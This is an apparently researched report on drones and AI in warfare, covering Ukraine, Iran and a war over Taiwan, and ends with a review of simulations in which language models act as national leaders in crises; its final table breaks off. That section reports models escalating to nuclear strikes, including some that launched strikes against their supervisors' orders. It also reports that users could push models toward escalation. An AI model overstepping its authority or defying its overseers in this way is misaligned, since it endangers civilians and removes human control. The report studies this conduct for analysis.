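The definition of "at scale" also matters. The same report relays a claim that Russia was already launching 30 to 50 drones a day, in test groups of two to six, that picked their own targets. That would be 900 to 1,500 a month, which is a lot for a trial but very few compared with the millions of FPV drones that each side makes in a year.

Zelensky's forecast is the hardest to score because he gave no date by which it could fail. He told the UN General Assembly on 24 September 2025 that it was "only a matter of time, not much", before fully autonomous drones were fighting each other and targeting people (Michigan Public's *Ukraine issues a stark warning about a global arms race* (2025)). Part of this may already have come true, if the test near Chasiv Yar happened in 2024 as its developer says. In the same speech he called the drones then in mass use simple and "without AI yet",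 which was close to the truth. Prediction wasn't his only purpose, since Kyiv was also offering its allies access to its drone technology, as the Washington Examiner's *World is ‘living through the most destructive arms race’* (2025) reported.

A mistake in the AEI essay shows that a description of current conditions can also fail as a forecast. The essay stated that Ukraine regularly shot down nearly 100 per cent of Russia's long-range drones, and that they were therefore more useful as distractions and for reconnaissance. By October 2025, about a fifth were getting through.

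### A forecast for 2027

Zelensky told the UN on 23 September 2026 that there was a real possibility that, as early as 2027, AI as well as people would decide what happens on the battlefield, the Greek broadcaster Skai reported. He was arguing for peace before that happens. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reports a slightly stronger warning, that AI could "lead" decisions rather than share in them.

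Whether the forecast comes true depends on what "decide" means. If it includes choosing which trucks to mark on a pilot's screen, software was already deciding in 2026. A stricter test would be whether either army routinely uses drones that pick their own targets by the end of 2027. Representatives of Ukraine's arms industry told RBC-Ukraine in October 2026 that in most systems a commander or operator still makes the final decision to fire. But the legal obstacles may be weakening. According to a Washington Post report cited by RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian diplomats got a provision on human control over lethal force removed from a draft UN text in late September.

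At least some units will likely use such drones routinely in 2027, since both sides have apparently tested them and the parts are cheap. This will be hard to prove, because drones without a link leave few records and neither army has much reason to publish numbers.

Danylo Tsvok, who heads AI work for Ukraine's defence ministry, expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia in three to five years, according to *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026, in The Jerusalem Post). He says the system with more data and a better understanding of it will gain the advantage. His forecast will be difficult to score even in 2031, because the winner of almost any war could claim to have had the better system.

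### Direction, dates and decisiveness

Forecasts of the direction of change have been the most accurate. Observers of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war expected guided missiles to matter more, observers of the war in Karabakh expected the same of drones, and others expected jamming to shift more of a drone's work to software. All three forecasts were right, and each rested on a cause that was easy to see and that lasted.

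Predicted dates were much less accurate, because it is hard to tell from a demonstration how long it will take to train crews, find parts and fix what the enemy breaks. Optimists started their estimates from the first successful video, while pessimists started from the latest failure. Ukraine's machine-vision drones took about two years to go from a working prototype to wide use, though the work was less urgent because fibre-optic cable was available as a substitute.

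Claims that a weapon would decide a war did worst, usually because the forecaster had watched it before the enemy adapted. Russia's missile campaign, for example, began as an attempt to paralyze Ukraine quickly and became a long effort to wear down its economy, according to RUSI research reported by Forces News. The forecast of a Russian collapse within months of June 2026 failed for similar reasons. The Latvian service made a more modest claim in January 2026, that drones make the war more dynamic tactically but reduce either side's chance of a strategic breakthrough, and by December neither side had achieved one.

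## Would these lessons hold in a war over Taiwan?

A Chinese attack on Taiwan is the great-power war that American planners and think tanks rehearse most often. China claims the self-governing island and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has not promised to fight for it. The Pentagon's 2026 National Defense Strategy ranks China second, behind homeland defence, according to *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College. Even so, a war over Taiwan would test the lessons of Ukraine and Iran more severely than any other likely war.

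### Three wars side by side

The Australian Army Research Centre's *Translating Ukraine Lessons for the Pacific Theatre* proposes passing each lesson through four filters: distance, terrain and weather, politics, and the enemy's capability. The table divides the military side into eight conditions.

| Condition | Ukraine | Iran, 2026 | A war over Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Shared land border; most drone attacks within 20 km of the front | American bases and Gulf cities within reach of Iranian drones | A strait 130 km wide at its narrowest; Okinawa about 650 km away, Guam about 2,750 km |
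| Terrain | Mostly open farmland | Mainly fixed sites on land | Open sea, then beaches, cities and forested mountains |
| Air defences | Dense on both sides but short of missiles | Too weak to stop American aircraft | Dense on both sides |
| Control of the air | Neither side | United States and Israel | Contested, with China close to its own airfields |
| Satellites | Ukraine relies on Western ones, and neither side destroys any | The United States uses its own freely | Both sides own many and would probably attack the other's |
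| Jamming | Strongest near the front | Too weak to cut American networks | Probably strong over wide areas |
| Industrial output | Millions of drones a year on each side, many with Chinese parts | The United States fires interceptors faster than it makes them | China makes most of the world's drones; Taiwan could be cut off |
| Time to adapt | Nearly five years | Under eight weeks of heavy fighting | Some missiles might run out in a week |

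According to the Australian paper, fighting in space would be one of the fundamental differences from Ukraine, because both sides in the Pacific would depend on their own satellites for communications, targeting and navigation. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to assume from now on that connections will be poor or absent in most of its operations.

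Soldiers inland would be harder for drones to spot in Taiwan than in Ukraine, because forest covers 60 per cent of Taiwan, compared with nearly 17 per cent of Ukraine. Heavy rain also weakens radio and satellite signals, heat wears out batteries, and typhoons can strike from May to November. Ships crossing the strait would be easier to spot, because they have no tree cover and cameras face far less visual clutter at sea.

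### Crossing 130 kilometres

A fleet sailing at 15 knots (28 km/h) would take about 4.7 hours to cross the strait at its narrowest point. The table shows how long a ship would be within range of different drones launched from Taiwan's shore, assuming the drones work as well there as in Ukraine.

| Weapon | Reach | Time in range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV drone | 20 km | 43 minutes |
| Standard Hornet | 50 km | 1.8 hours |
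| Fibre-optic drone with a relay | 60 km | 2.1 hours |
| Modified Hornet | 200 km | The whole crossing |
| Sea Baby, a Ukrainian explosive boat | 1,000 km | The whole crossing |

Many ships would sail from more distant ports, and the largest would probably stay offshore and send in smaller craft. FPV drones would therefore matter mostly in the last hour, against landing craft and the troops leaving them. A modified Hornet could reach the Chinese coast, but its warhead of up to 4.5 kg is meant for trucks. The warhead might wreck a ship's radar or set fire to vehicles on deck, but it would rarely sink a large transport.

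Explosive boats are a better model for attacking ships. *Ukraine's Drone War*, Kasapoğlu's 2026 report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, credits Ukraine with destroying or damaging about 30 per cent of the naval forces centred on Russia's Black Sea Fleet. One such boat, the Sea Baby, carries a payload of nearly a tonne. Kasapoğlu attributes the boats' success mainly to satellite links, including Starlink, which let people on shore steer them throughout the attack.

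China might cut those links. Russia also could not easily replace the warships it lost, because Turkey closed the straits into the Black Sea to warships in 2022. China, by contrast, has the world's largest navy and would be fighting beside its own coast. Ukraine has shown that small boats can make a sea dangerous for warships, but not that they can stop a landing by hundreds of ships under air cover.

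Distance would be the biggest problem for American forces. A Shahed-type drone flying at 180 km/h from Okinawa would need about 3.6 hours to reach Taiwan, and an invasion fleet could sail 100 km in that time. The drone would need updated target positions during the flight, or software that could search for the ships itself. A drone from Guam would need more than 15 hours. If its crew launched it as the fleet left port, it would arrive about ten hours after the first landing.

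American fighter jets have a similar problem. Bronk (2025) writes in the Foreign Affairs essay *America's Drone Delusion* that their combat radius is 350 to 600 miles (about 560 to 970 km), so they would need tanker aircraft that China could attack.

*Swarms over the Strait* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States consider storing short- and medium-range drones on Taiwan before a war. It warns that the United States would have to weigh the military benefit against the political risk, since China might treat the deliveries as a provocation.

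### Hellscape and Replicator

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the region, told The Washington Post in 2024 that he wanted to fill the Taiwan Strait with unmanned weapons to make Chinese forces' lives "utterly miserable for a month" and gain time for the rest of his forces. CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* describes this plan, known as Hellscape, as using very large numbers of drones in the air, on the water and below it, ideally launched from Taiwan. They would scout, jam, lay mines and attack ships and aircraft. Hellscape is meant to delay an invasion, so even if it worked as planned, the defense could fail if no other forces arrived after a month.

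The Replicator programme was supposed to supply some of the drones, but it fell far short of its goal of fielding thousands by August 2025. DefenseScoop (2025), citing current and former officials, reported that hundreds had arrived by then. The exact number is secret, according to The Washington Times (2025). Officials told MeriTalk that thousands more were on contract and called this major progress. That may be fair for a procurement system used to much longer schedules, but drones still on contract would not have been available to defend Taiwan that summer.

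The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Responsible Statecraft, reported the causes. Some systems were unreliable, some cost too much or took too long to build in quantity, and some existed only as concepts when officials chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones in an attack. Hellscape depends on such software, and more factories would not have provided it.

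By November 2025 the Pentagon had moved the whole portfolio to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group within Special Operations Command, according to The Washington Times. The group's task is to supply larger one-way attack drones and small unmanned boats. A separate programme, Drone Dominance, buys small attack drones. In *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing held that March, officials described inviting 25 manufacturers to a contest judged by soldiers. The winners were to share orders for 30,000 drones, and three more rounds would follow. The programme has $1.1 billion, and the committee's chairman expected it to deliver 300,000 drones by 2027.

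That works out at about $3,700 a drone. The total number of drones is less than three weeks' output for Ukraine, if Ukraine builds the 6 to 7 million FPV drones that the programme's manager expected in 2026. These are infantry weapons, so they would be useful on a beach only if someone had already shipped them there.

The Pentagon has reorganised twice more since the hearing. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created an office for unmanned systems that took authority away from the army, navy and air force (Scanlon, 2026, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), and two weeks later he asked for $50 billion to expand drone production (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*).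 The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had already suggested giving up some expensive weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones if Congress refused the money (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Whether that would be a good trade depends on what the expensive weapons would do in a war over Taiwan, and war games give some indication of that.

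### What happens in the war games

*The First Battle of the Next War* describes the best-known invasion wargame, which CSIS ran 24 times. The United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the landing in most scenarios, but they lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members. China also lost heavily. Repeating a game with different assumptions shows which assumptions change the result.

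In several CSIS war games, the United States used up some types of long-range missile within the first week, and Taiwan ran out of anti-ship cruise missiles just as fast. American submarines did great damage to Chinese landing ships, while destroyers and aircraft carriers were highly exposed to Chinese missiles. Replacing long-range missiles with short-range drones would therefore be a mistake in the opening days, but cheap drones that could reach the strait might be more valuable once the missiles ran out.

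CSIS calculates, partly from what Ukraine and Russia use, that the United States and Taiwan need at least hundreds of thousands of cheap drones. Because this figure draws on a different war, it could be too high or too low. It could be too high because Ukraine spreads its drones along a front of about 1,100 km, whereas only a limited number of Taiwan's beaches suit a large landing. It could be too low because sinking a ship takes far more explosive than stopping a truck. Ukraine's mix also has too few long-range drones for the Pacific. According to the Australian paper, they made up only about 30,000 of the 4 million drones Ukraine was making each year.

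*Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) describes a two-day war game that the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, held in November 2025 to test the use of underwater drones. Former officials, scholars and industry experts played the American and Chinese sides over three turns. The American side had AI-controlled underwater drones with a range of more than 1,000 km, which could lay explosive charges against ships while keeping radio silence. Weapons like these are still in development.

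The drones' success in the game depended on where they were used. In the shallow, narrow Taiwan Strait, China found and destroyed them faster than new ones could get in. In the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, swarms of drones sank Chinese ships. They had little role in the South China Sea. Garlauskas concludes that they would be useful but not decisive. The game's control team set the losses in the Taiwan Strait using its own judgement of Chinese countermeasures, so the game is better evidence of what experts expect than of how the drones would perform.

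In the game, a Chinese frigate sank, apparently hit by a torpedo or an underwater drone. The Chinese team assumed that the United States was involved, even though the attack left no trace of who was responsible. It then moved from inspecting cargo ships to a full blockade and limited strikes on Taiwanese bases.

Hellscape would work less well against a blockade than against an invasion. CSIS's *Report Launch* describes a second war game, which CSIS ran 26 times. In that game, China first sends its coast guard and maritime militia to board merchant ships. Drones could sink a coast guard vessel, but Taiwan would then have fired first on what China calls law enforcement.

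Some war games compare different ways to equip a force. The Mitchell Institute, an air-power think tank, had players fight with two versions of the US Air Force, one of which had fewer fighters but more bombers and more drones that accompany crewed aircraft. Every player preferred that version, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight*. The institute and the magazine both belong to an association that campaigns for the air force. The game also compared only air forces, and a navy or a Taiwanese army might have spent the money differently.

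### Numbers against quality

The most general study of the question is *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), published by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon. The study examines the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, central and local command, and cyber attack and cyber defence. It recommends that the US military use AI to increase mass, deceive opponents, support local initiative and strengthen cyber resilience.

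The argument for mass rests on Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. If every weapon on each side can fire at the enemy throughout the battle, a side's fighting strength is

strength = effectiveness × number²

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes a RAND example in which 300 robotic jets fight 950 cheap aircraft, and each jet is nine times as effective as an enemy aircraft. Each side's strength is the effectiveness of its aircraft multiplied by the square of their number, so the jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the cheap aircraft's is 950², or 902,500. The cheap side wins with about 300 aircraft left. Under this formula, having three times as many aircraft cancels out a ninefold advantage in effectiveness.

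Robotic fighters could also make a large air force cheaper. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a simple robotic fighter. At that ratio, 950 robotic fighters would cost the same as about 200 J-20s.

Under the square law, a force does much worse if it arrives in pieces. Suppose the 950 aircraft come in two waves of 475 because the tankers, runways or launchers can handle only half at a time. The 300 jets beat the first wave and have about 255 left, then beat the second and have about 200 left. The 950 would have won if they had arrived together, and the force that has to cross the Pacific is the one more likely to arrive in waves. This example assumes that the jets do not run out of missiles. In practice they might, which could save the second wave.

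Kasapoğlu, who is much more enthusiastic about drones than most analysts, also distrusts the model because Lanchester's equations give each weapon a fixed effectiveness, while a drone's effectiveness in Ukraine changes with jamming, software, terrain and the pilot's skill. A jammer that cut the links to all 950 aircraft could make them almost useless at once. RAND's result therefore supports using large numbers of aircraft that can fight without a link and gather in one place, and neither condition is easy to meet.

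Burdette's team expects AI to help forces hide as well as find each other. Software could run swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic and schedule troop movements for when no satellite is overhead. The team adds that combining reports from many sensors into one correct picture is "NP-hard", meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. But that describes the worst cases, and commanders usually need only a good enough picture, which approximate methods often provide. A more serious limit is that more computing power cannot supply information the sensors never collected. In a strait full of fishing boats, ferries and decoys, a program like Maven might produce many targets quickly and still miss the ships carrying the troops.

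### China's lessons and China's factories

The Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), calls the kind of war it expects "intelligentized." In its official history of modern war, armies first acquired engines, then computer networks, and are now acquiring AI that can sense, help commanders decide and control unmanned weapons. The idea predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the PLA has been fitting that war into a theory it already held, much as officers did with the Spanish Civil War in the 1930s.

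Chinese writers discuss Ukraine in detail. RAND (2026) compiled senior officers' public statements and more than 100 articles on the PLA's use of AI. The articles appeared between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with PLA links. They are good evidence of what officers are allowed to discuss in public, but weaker evidence of war plans. Authors in these journals also have reasons to praise official policy.

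The lesson that should worry Washington most concerns industrial capacity and has little to do with AI. The Australian paper cites Chinese academics who say the West's technological advantage over Russia faded as the war went on. They argue that if a country accepts high losses in a long war, industrial capacity and mobilisation can matter more than modern equipment. China would prefer to win quickly, but these academics see a long war as an acceptable second choice. They may be overconfident, because Russia has taken heavy losses for small gains and did not have to supply its army by sea, as China would.

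China also learns from Russia directly. Samuel Bendett, an analyst quoted by Pacific Forum, says Russia obtains Chinese components for its drones while China studies how Russia uses them at the front.

China's control of the parts is one of the best-documented differences between the wars:

- It makes 80 to 90 per cent of the drones sold worldwide and 90 per cent of the strong magnets used in their motors, according to Kasapoğlu.
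- Nearly all Ukrainian drones contain Chinese parts or materials, in the same report.
- Ukraine's foreign intelligence chief, Oleh Ivashchenko, said in 2025 that about 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones came from China. Ukraine has an interest in that claim, but both sides' dependence on China is not in serious dispute.
- American small drones cost 5 to 25 times as much as Chinese ones, the Senate committee's chairman said.

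China has sold drone parts to both sides of the war in Ukraine, though its export restrictions have hurt Ukraine more. In a war over Taiwan, China would be one of the combatants and could stop exports on the first day. The United States could then build only as many drones as its stored parts and non-Chinese suppliers allowed. Chinese factories could keep making millions of drones unless American missiles or a shortage of imported chips stopped them.

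### Revolution, addition or distraction

Kasapoğlu argues that warfare has undergone a revolution. Drones can now find and attack almost anything that moves in a belt of about 20 miles (32 km) along Ukraine's front, so armies can no longer gather a large force and break through. By his figures, 64 to 96 Ukrainian soldiers can hold a mile of forward line, while Germany had about 3,500 men per mile in 1915. The German figure includes whole divisions and the Ukrainian one only the foremost infantry, so the comparison exaggerates the change, but the change is still very large.

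His best evidence that Western armies are unprepared comes from Hedgehog 2025, a NATO exercise in Estonia. About ten Ukrainians with drones and the Delta map reportedly "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles and made 30 other strikes in half a day, against a force of several thousand. Scharre (2026) argues that the United States used to have a long lead in stealth and precision weapons, but drones and AI are spreading to its enemies, and smaller states can now hit American forces far behind the front.

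The opposing school sees drones as an addition to older forces. Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in 2023 that tank losses in Ukraine were similar to those in the world wars, and that well-prepared defences had been stopping attacks since 1917. In his account, how well troops used cover, dispersion and combined arms mattered most. Antonio Calcara and co-authors studied Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and called the supposed drone revolution "at least premature and probably exaggerated", as quoted by CNAS. They argued that drones continue an old contest between hiding and finding, which favours armies with good air defences and electronic warfare.

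Both arguments date from before FPV drones became the main cause of battlefield deaths in Ukraine, and Biddle would now have to explain why vehicles rarely survive near the front line. More recent work supports the school, though. CNAS (2024) found in its study of Ukraine that neither side had gained a decisive edge, partly because each quickly copied the other. RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* argues against replacing artillery and aircraft with drones. Even Kasapoğlu agrees, since Ukraine relies on drones partly because it lacks soldiers, shells and aircraft.

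Bronk, an air-power specialist at RUSI, thinks the war in Ukraine is a misleading guide to one in the Pacific. He argues that ships, aircraft and missiles would decide an American war with China, and that small drones cannot reach the fight or shoot down fast aircraft at high altitude. Drones that could keep up with fighters would cost as much as $20 to 30 million each, too expensive to be expendable. He puts the longest range of common fibre-optic drones at about 15 miles (24 km). Relays reportedly allow 60 km, which is still less than half the width of the Taiwan Strait.

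His best evidence is what China buys. It has the world's largest drone industry, yet its military spends mainly on crewed aircraft, warships and missiles, and should have about 1,000 J-20 stealth fighters by 2030. The US Air Force bought 48 F-35As in 2025. China also has roughly 60 modern radar aircraft to direct its fighters, while the United States has 16 in working order, all of them worn out. But China can wait to buy small drones, because its factories could switch to military models faster than any rival's. Its purchases therefore show that it expects to need ships and fighters, but they are much weaker evidence that it thinks small drones are unimportant.

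These positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Bronk accepts that hundreds of thousands or even millions of small drones could greatly help Taiwan repel a landing. *A Defense of Taiwan with Ukrainian Characteristics* (Bailey and Kagan, 2024) reaches the same conclusion, because a successful invasion has to end in ground combat. The main dispute is over how the United States should spend its money. A dollar spent on FPV drones for Taiwan's army probably buys more defence than a dollar spent on them for the US Air Force, which, as War on the Rocks argues, needs drones with more range, autonomy and ability to survive.

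On the evidence so far, Bronk is right about the first weeks at sea and in the air, and Kasapoğlu is closer to right about the fighting on the beaches. If a war outlasted the stocks of expensive weapons, Kasapoğlu's case would be stronger, and China would have the larger drone industry.

### Which lessons survive

Jamming would also push commanders toward autonomous weapons in a war over Taiwan, and more strongly than it does in current wars. A commander on Okinawa who has lost access to satellites might have to let drones find ships on their own. That would be less dangerous to civilians on open water than in a city, but the strait is one of the world's busier shipping lanes, and Chinese civilian ferries would probably carry some of the troops.

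The Iran war's lesson about interceptor stocks would apply almost unchanged in a war over Taiwan. So would the case for cheap defences against cheap drones. The US Army has ordered 13,000 Merops counter-drone systems at about $15,000 each, which would help protect bases from Shahed-type drones but not from ballistic missiles.

Ukraine's hit and interception rates are poor guides to a war over Taiwan. The hit rates come mostly from attacks on vehicles that a pilot had already seen. The interception rate depends on crews spread over hundreds of kilometres, whereas Taiwan is only about 140 km across at its widest. The campaign against Russian trucks might have a parallel in attacks on Chinese supply ships after a landing, because troops ashore would need fuel and ammunition delivered every day through a few ports and beaches.

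Ukraine's rapid improvement of its drones may be its hardest strength for Taiwan to copy, because it depends on lorries and trains reaching the front and on parts arriving from abroad. Under a blockade, Taiwan could still improve its software but would struggle to replace its hardware. The Washington Examiner's *What Taiwan can and can’t learn from Ukraine* predicts that the island would fight mostly with what it has when the war begins. CSIS estimates that Taiwan is still waiting for roughly $32 billion of American weapons it has ordered, including Altius drones.

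## What simulations add about AI and escalation

The war games over Taiwan mostly test weapons and plans. Other simulations test how a war between great powers that both use AI might escalate. The main worry is inadvertent escalation, in which a war grows wider or more violent than either side intended. People play some of these simulations, and language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play others.

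### How software could widen a war

Leaders in past crises usually had time to find out that an alarm was false. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems from 1977 to 1984, nearly three a week, and officers had to assess each one before they could dismiss it. Faster weapons and faster planning software would leave less time for such checks. In the extreme case, which American writers call "hyperwar" and Chinese writers call a battlefield "singularity", combat moves too fast for people to follow, and armies hand decisions to machines because they fear losing to an enemy that has already done so. CNAS (2021) warned that people might then lose control over both escalation and ending the war. For example, if a drone searching for ships had no radio link, it would not receive news of a ceasefire.

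Machines that react to each other could also start what CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* calls a "flash war", a military version of the stock-market flash crash of 6 May 2010. In that crash, automated selling helped push already falling American share prices down by another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, before they recovered almost as quickly.

Suppose each side's software answers every attack with 1.5 times as many shots as it received. One stray shot grows to more than 1,000 after 18 responses. That takes three minutes if each response takes ten seconds, but four and a half days if people take six hours to decide each one, which gives leaders time to talk. If each side answers with only 0.8 times as many shots, the firing dies out after about five shots in total, however fast the machines are. Speed is therefore dangerous mainly when the rules of response are also aggressive. In the 2010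 flash crash, an exchange automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds and prices then began to recover, but armies at war have no comparable mechanism to pause the fighting.

Uncrewed weapons also make signals harder to read. A government that sends a crewed ship towards a disputed island shows it is serious by putting lives at risk. An enemy might think a drone boat shows less resolve and sink it, while the owner regards the sinking as a grave attack. Software can misread signals too. A program trained to spot threats might mistake a ship turning away to calm a crisis for one moving into a better firing position.

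The most dangerous mechanism involves nuclear forces. Some satellites, radars and command networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, a problem that analysts call entanglement. A commander may attack them to win a conventional battle, and the other side may mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. China's DF-26 missile creates a similar ambiguity because it can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and software that recognises the launcher in an image cannot determine which one is loaded. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a shared sensor, a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

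An attack on warning satellites is more alarming if such attacks are rare in conventional war. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 1 per cent chance that the United States is about to attack their nuclear forces, and are sure that such an attack would begin with their warning satellites. If a conventional campaign would also hit those satellites half the time, losing them should raise the estimate only to 2 per cent. If a conventional campaign would hit them one time in 20, the estimate should rise to about 17 per cent. AI could add to the risk of mistaking a conventional attack for a nuclear one if software ranks targets by military value without data on which ones also serve nuclear forces.

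### RAND's war game of 2020

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a RAND war game with AI and autonomous systems. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how autonomous their weapons were to signal resolve. This is a risky signal because greater autonomy gives people less control over what happens next, and an enemy cannot see a software setting unless someone announces it.

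In RAND's game, crewed systems seemed to deter better than uncrewed ones, but replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment. RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation used the game to argue that strategists must now think about people deterring machines and machines deterring each other.

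RAND called its report exploratory. A war game like this contains no real autonomous weapons, so its organizers must decide how the machines behave. The game is therefore good evidence that experienced players can escalate unintentionally when they expect machines to act quickly, but weak evidence of how often real machines would cause escalation.

### Eight simulated countries

Language models made it possible to run hundreds of games without human players. The best-known early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), had eight copies of one model play the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies sent messages and chose among 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences. The experiment tested five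 models in three opening situations, one without any initial conflict, and ran each combination ten times.

They scored each action by its severity:

score = 2^x − 4

where x runs from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for a nuclear strike. A peaceful step therefore scored −2, a military show of force 4 and a nuclear strike 60. The table shows the results when the game began without a conflict.

| Model | Violent actions short of nuclear | Nuclear actions | Average score |
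|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6% | 0.20% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

Nuclear strikes made up only 0.21 per cent of actions in the GPT-3.5 games, but each game contained hundreds of actions, so there were an average of 1.2 strikes per simulated fortnight. A higher escalation score does not always mean more violence, because military build-ups and threats also add points. GPT-4 took no violent actions but scored more than twice as high as Llama-2-Chat, which had the lowest score and still sometimes used nuclear weapons.

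GPT-4-Base, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, once justified a nuclear strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Governments would be unlikely to use this model as it stands, but Rivera and colleagues point out that people can strip the safety training from other models fairly easily. They suggested that models escalate partly because scholars of international relations write more about how wars escalate than about how they calm down, but did not test this.

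The experiment gave models full authority and conflicting goals, and did not tell them they were in a simulation. It shows what the models did when nobody could overrule them, whereas a government adviser would see only a model's recommendation. All five models are now old, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a 2026 paper, summarises a later experiment in which 12 newer models behaved similarly and some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders.

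Other researchers found the behaviour easier to change. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that simple measures available to ordinary users substantially reduced escalation in a war game of the same design. That is encouraging for careful users, but it also means careless or hawkish users could probably push a model toward escalation.

### Experts and models in the same crisis

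An experiment with models alone cannot show whether people would have done better. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same crisis scenario to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models. In the scenario, an American aircraft carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The players first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the players had to plan what to do next.

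The models and the experts chose many actions at similar rates. Of 21 possible actions, the rates did not differ significantly for 16 with GPT-3.5, 10 with GPT-4 and 9 with GPT-4o, so the newer models were further from the experts by this measure. The models weren't simply more aggressive than the experts. All three were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick out targets.

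The models' behaviour after a cautious start was more worrying. Expert teams that de-escalated in the first round chose an aggressive action in the second 65 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. The uncertainty around these figures is wide, so only the larger gaps mean much.

Each model also had to write the discussion among its team's members. These simulated experts rarely disagreed, even when instructed to argue, which the researchers called "farcical harmony". Describing every member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the decisions. A staff is useful partly because somebody objects. A general who asked one of these models to simulate a debate would have received something that looked like a consensus of experts but was closer to a single opinion.

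### Nuclear crises between frontier models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gave newer models a harder test. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

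At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). In 76 per cent, a side threatened strategic nuclear strikes, meaning strikes on the enemy's homeland. The 95 per cent in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) is a different measure, the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals.

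Full strategic war occurred three times, but a model chose it only once. The rules sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, which an opponent could not tell from a decision. These accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's lesser choices into full strategic war, including one in which it had described its nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited".

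Nuclear threats seldom worked in Payne's simulations. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, and no model ever chose any of the eight options that gave ground. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

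The rules also explain part of the violence. On each turn, territory moved towards the side that had acted more aggressively, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession while its opponent attacked would lose ground, so refusing to concede was partly a sensible strategy. The rules did not decide everything, since GPT-5.2 stayed cautious in the open-ended games against other models and lost all of them. The models also faced none of the consequences that a real leader could, such as dead citizens or a hostile parliament.

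### One model, very different answers

CSIS and the company Scale AI used a much larger sample and a simpler task. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose a course of action in 151 written scenarios. They varied the countries and wording, asked each question five times, and collected 380,560 answers. In a crisis, a model could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear force. No model chose nuclear force in more than 2 per cent of its answers, but the models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

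Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, got almost the opposite result from a single decision framed as a move in a board game. Each model advised an already-armed country facing an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt told the model to win and did not mention civilians. Five of the nine models launched in most or nearly all runs.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, which makes it possible to compare the tests and not only the models:

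| Experiment | The model's task | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five options in a written crisis | Under 2% of answers |
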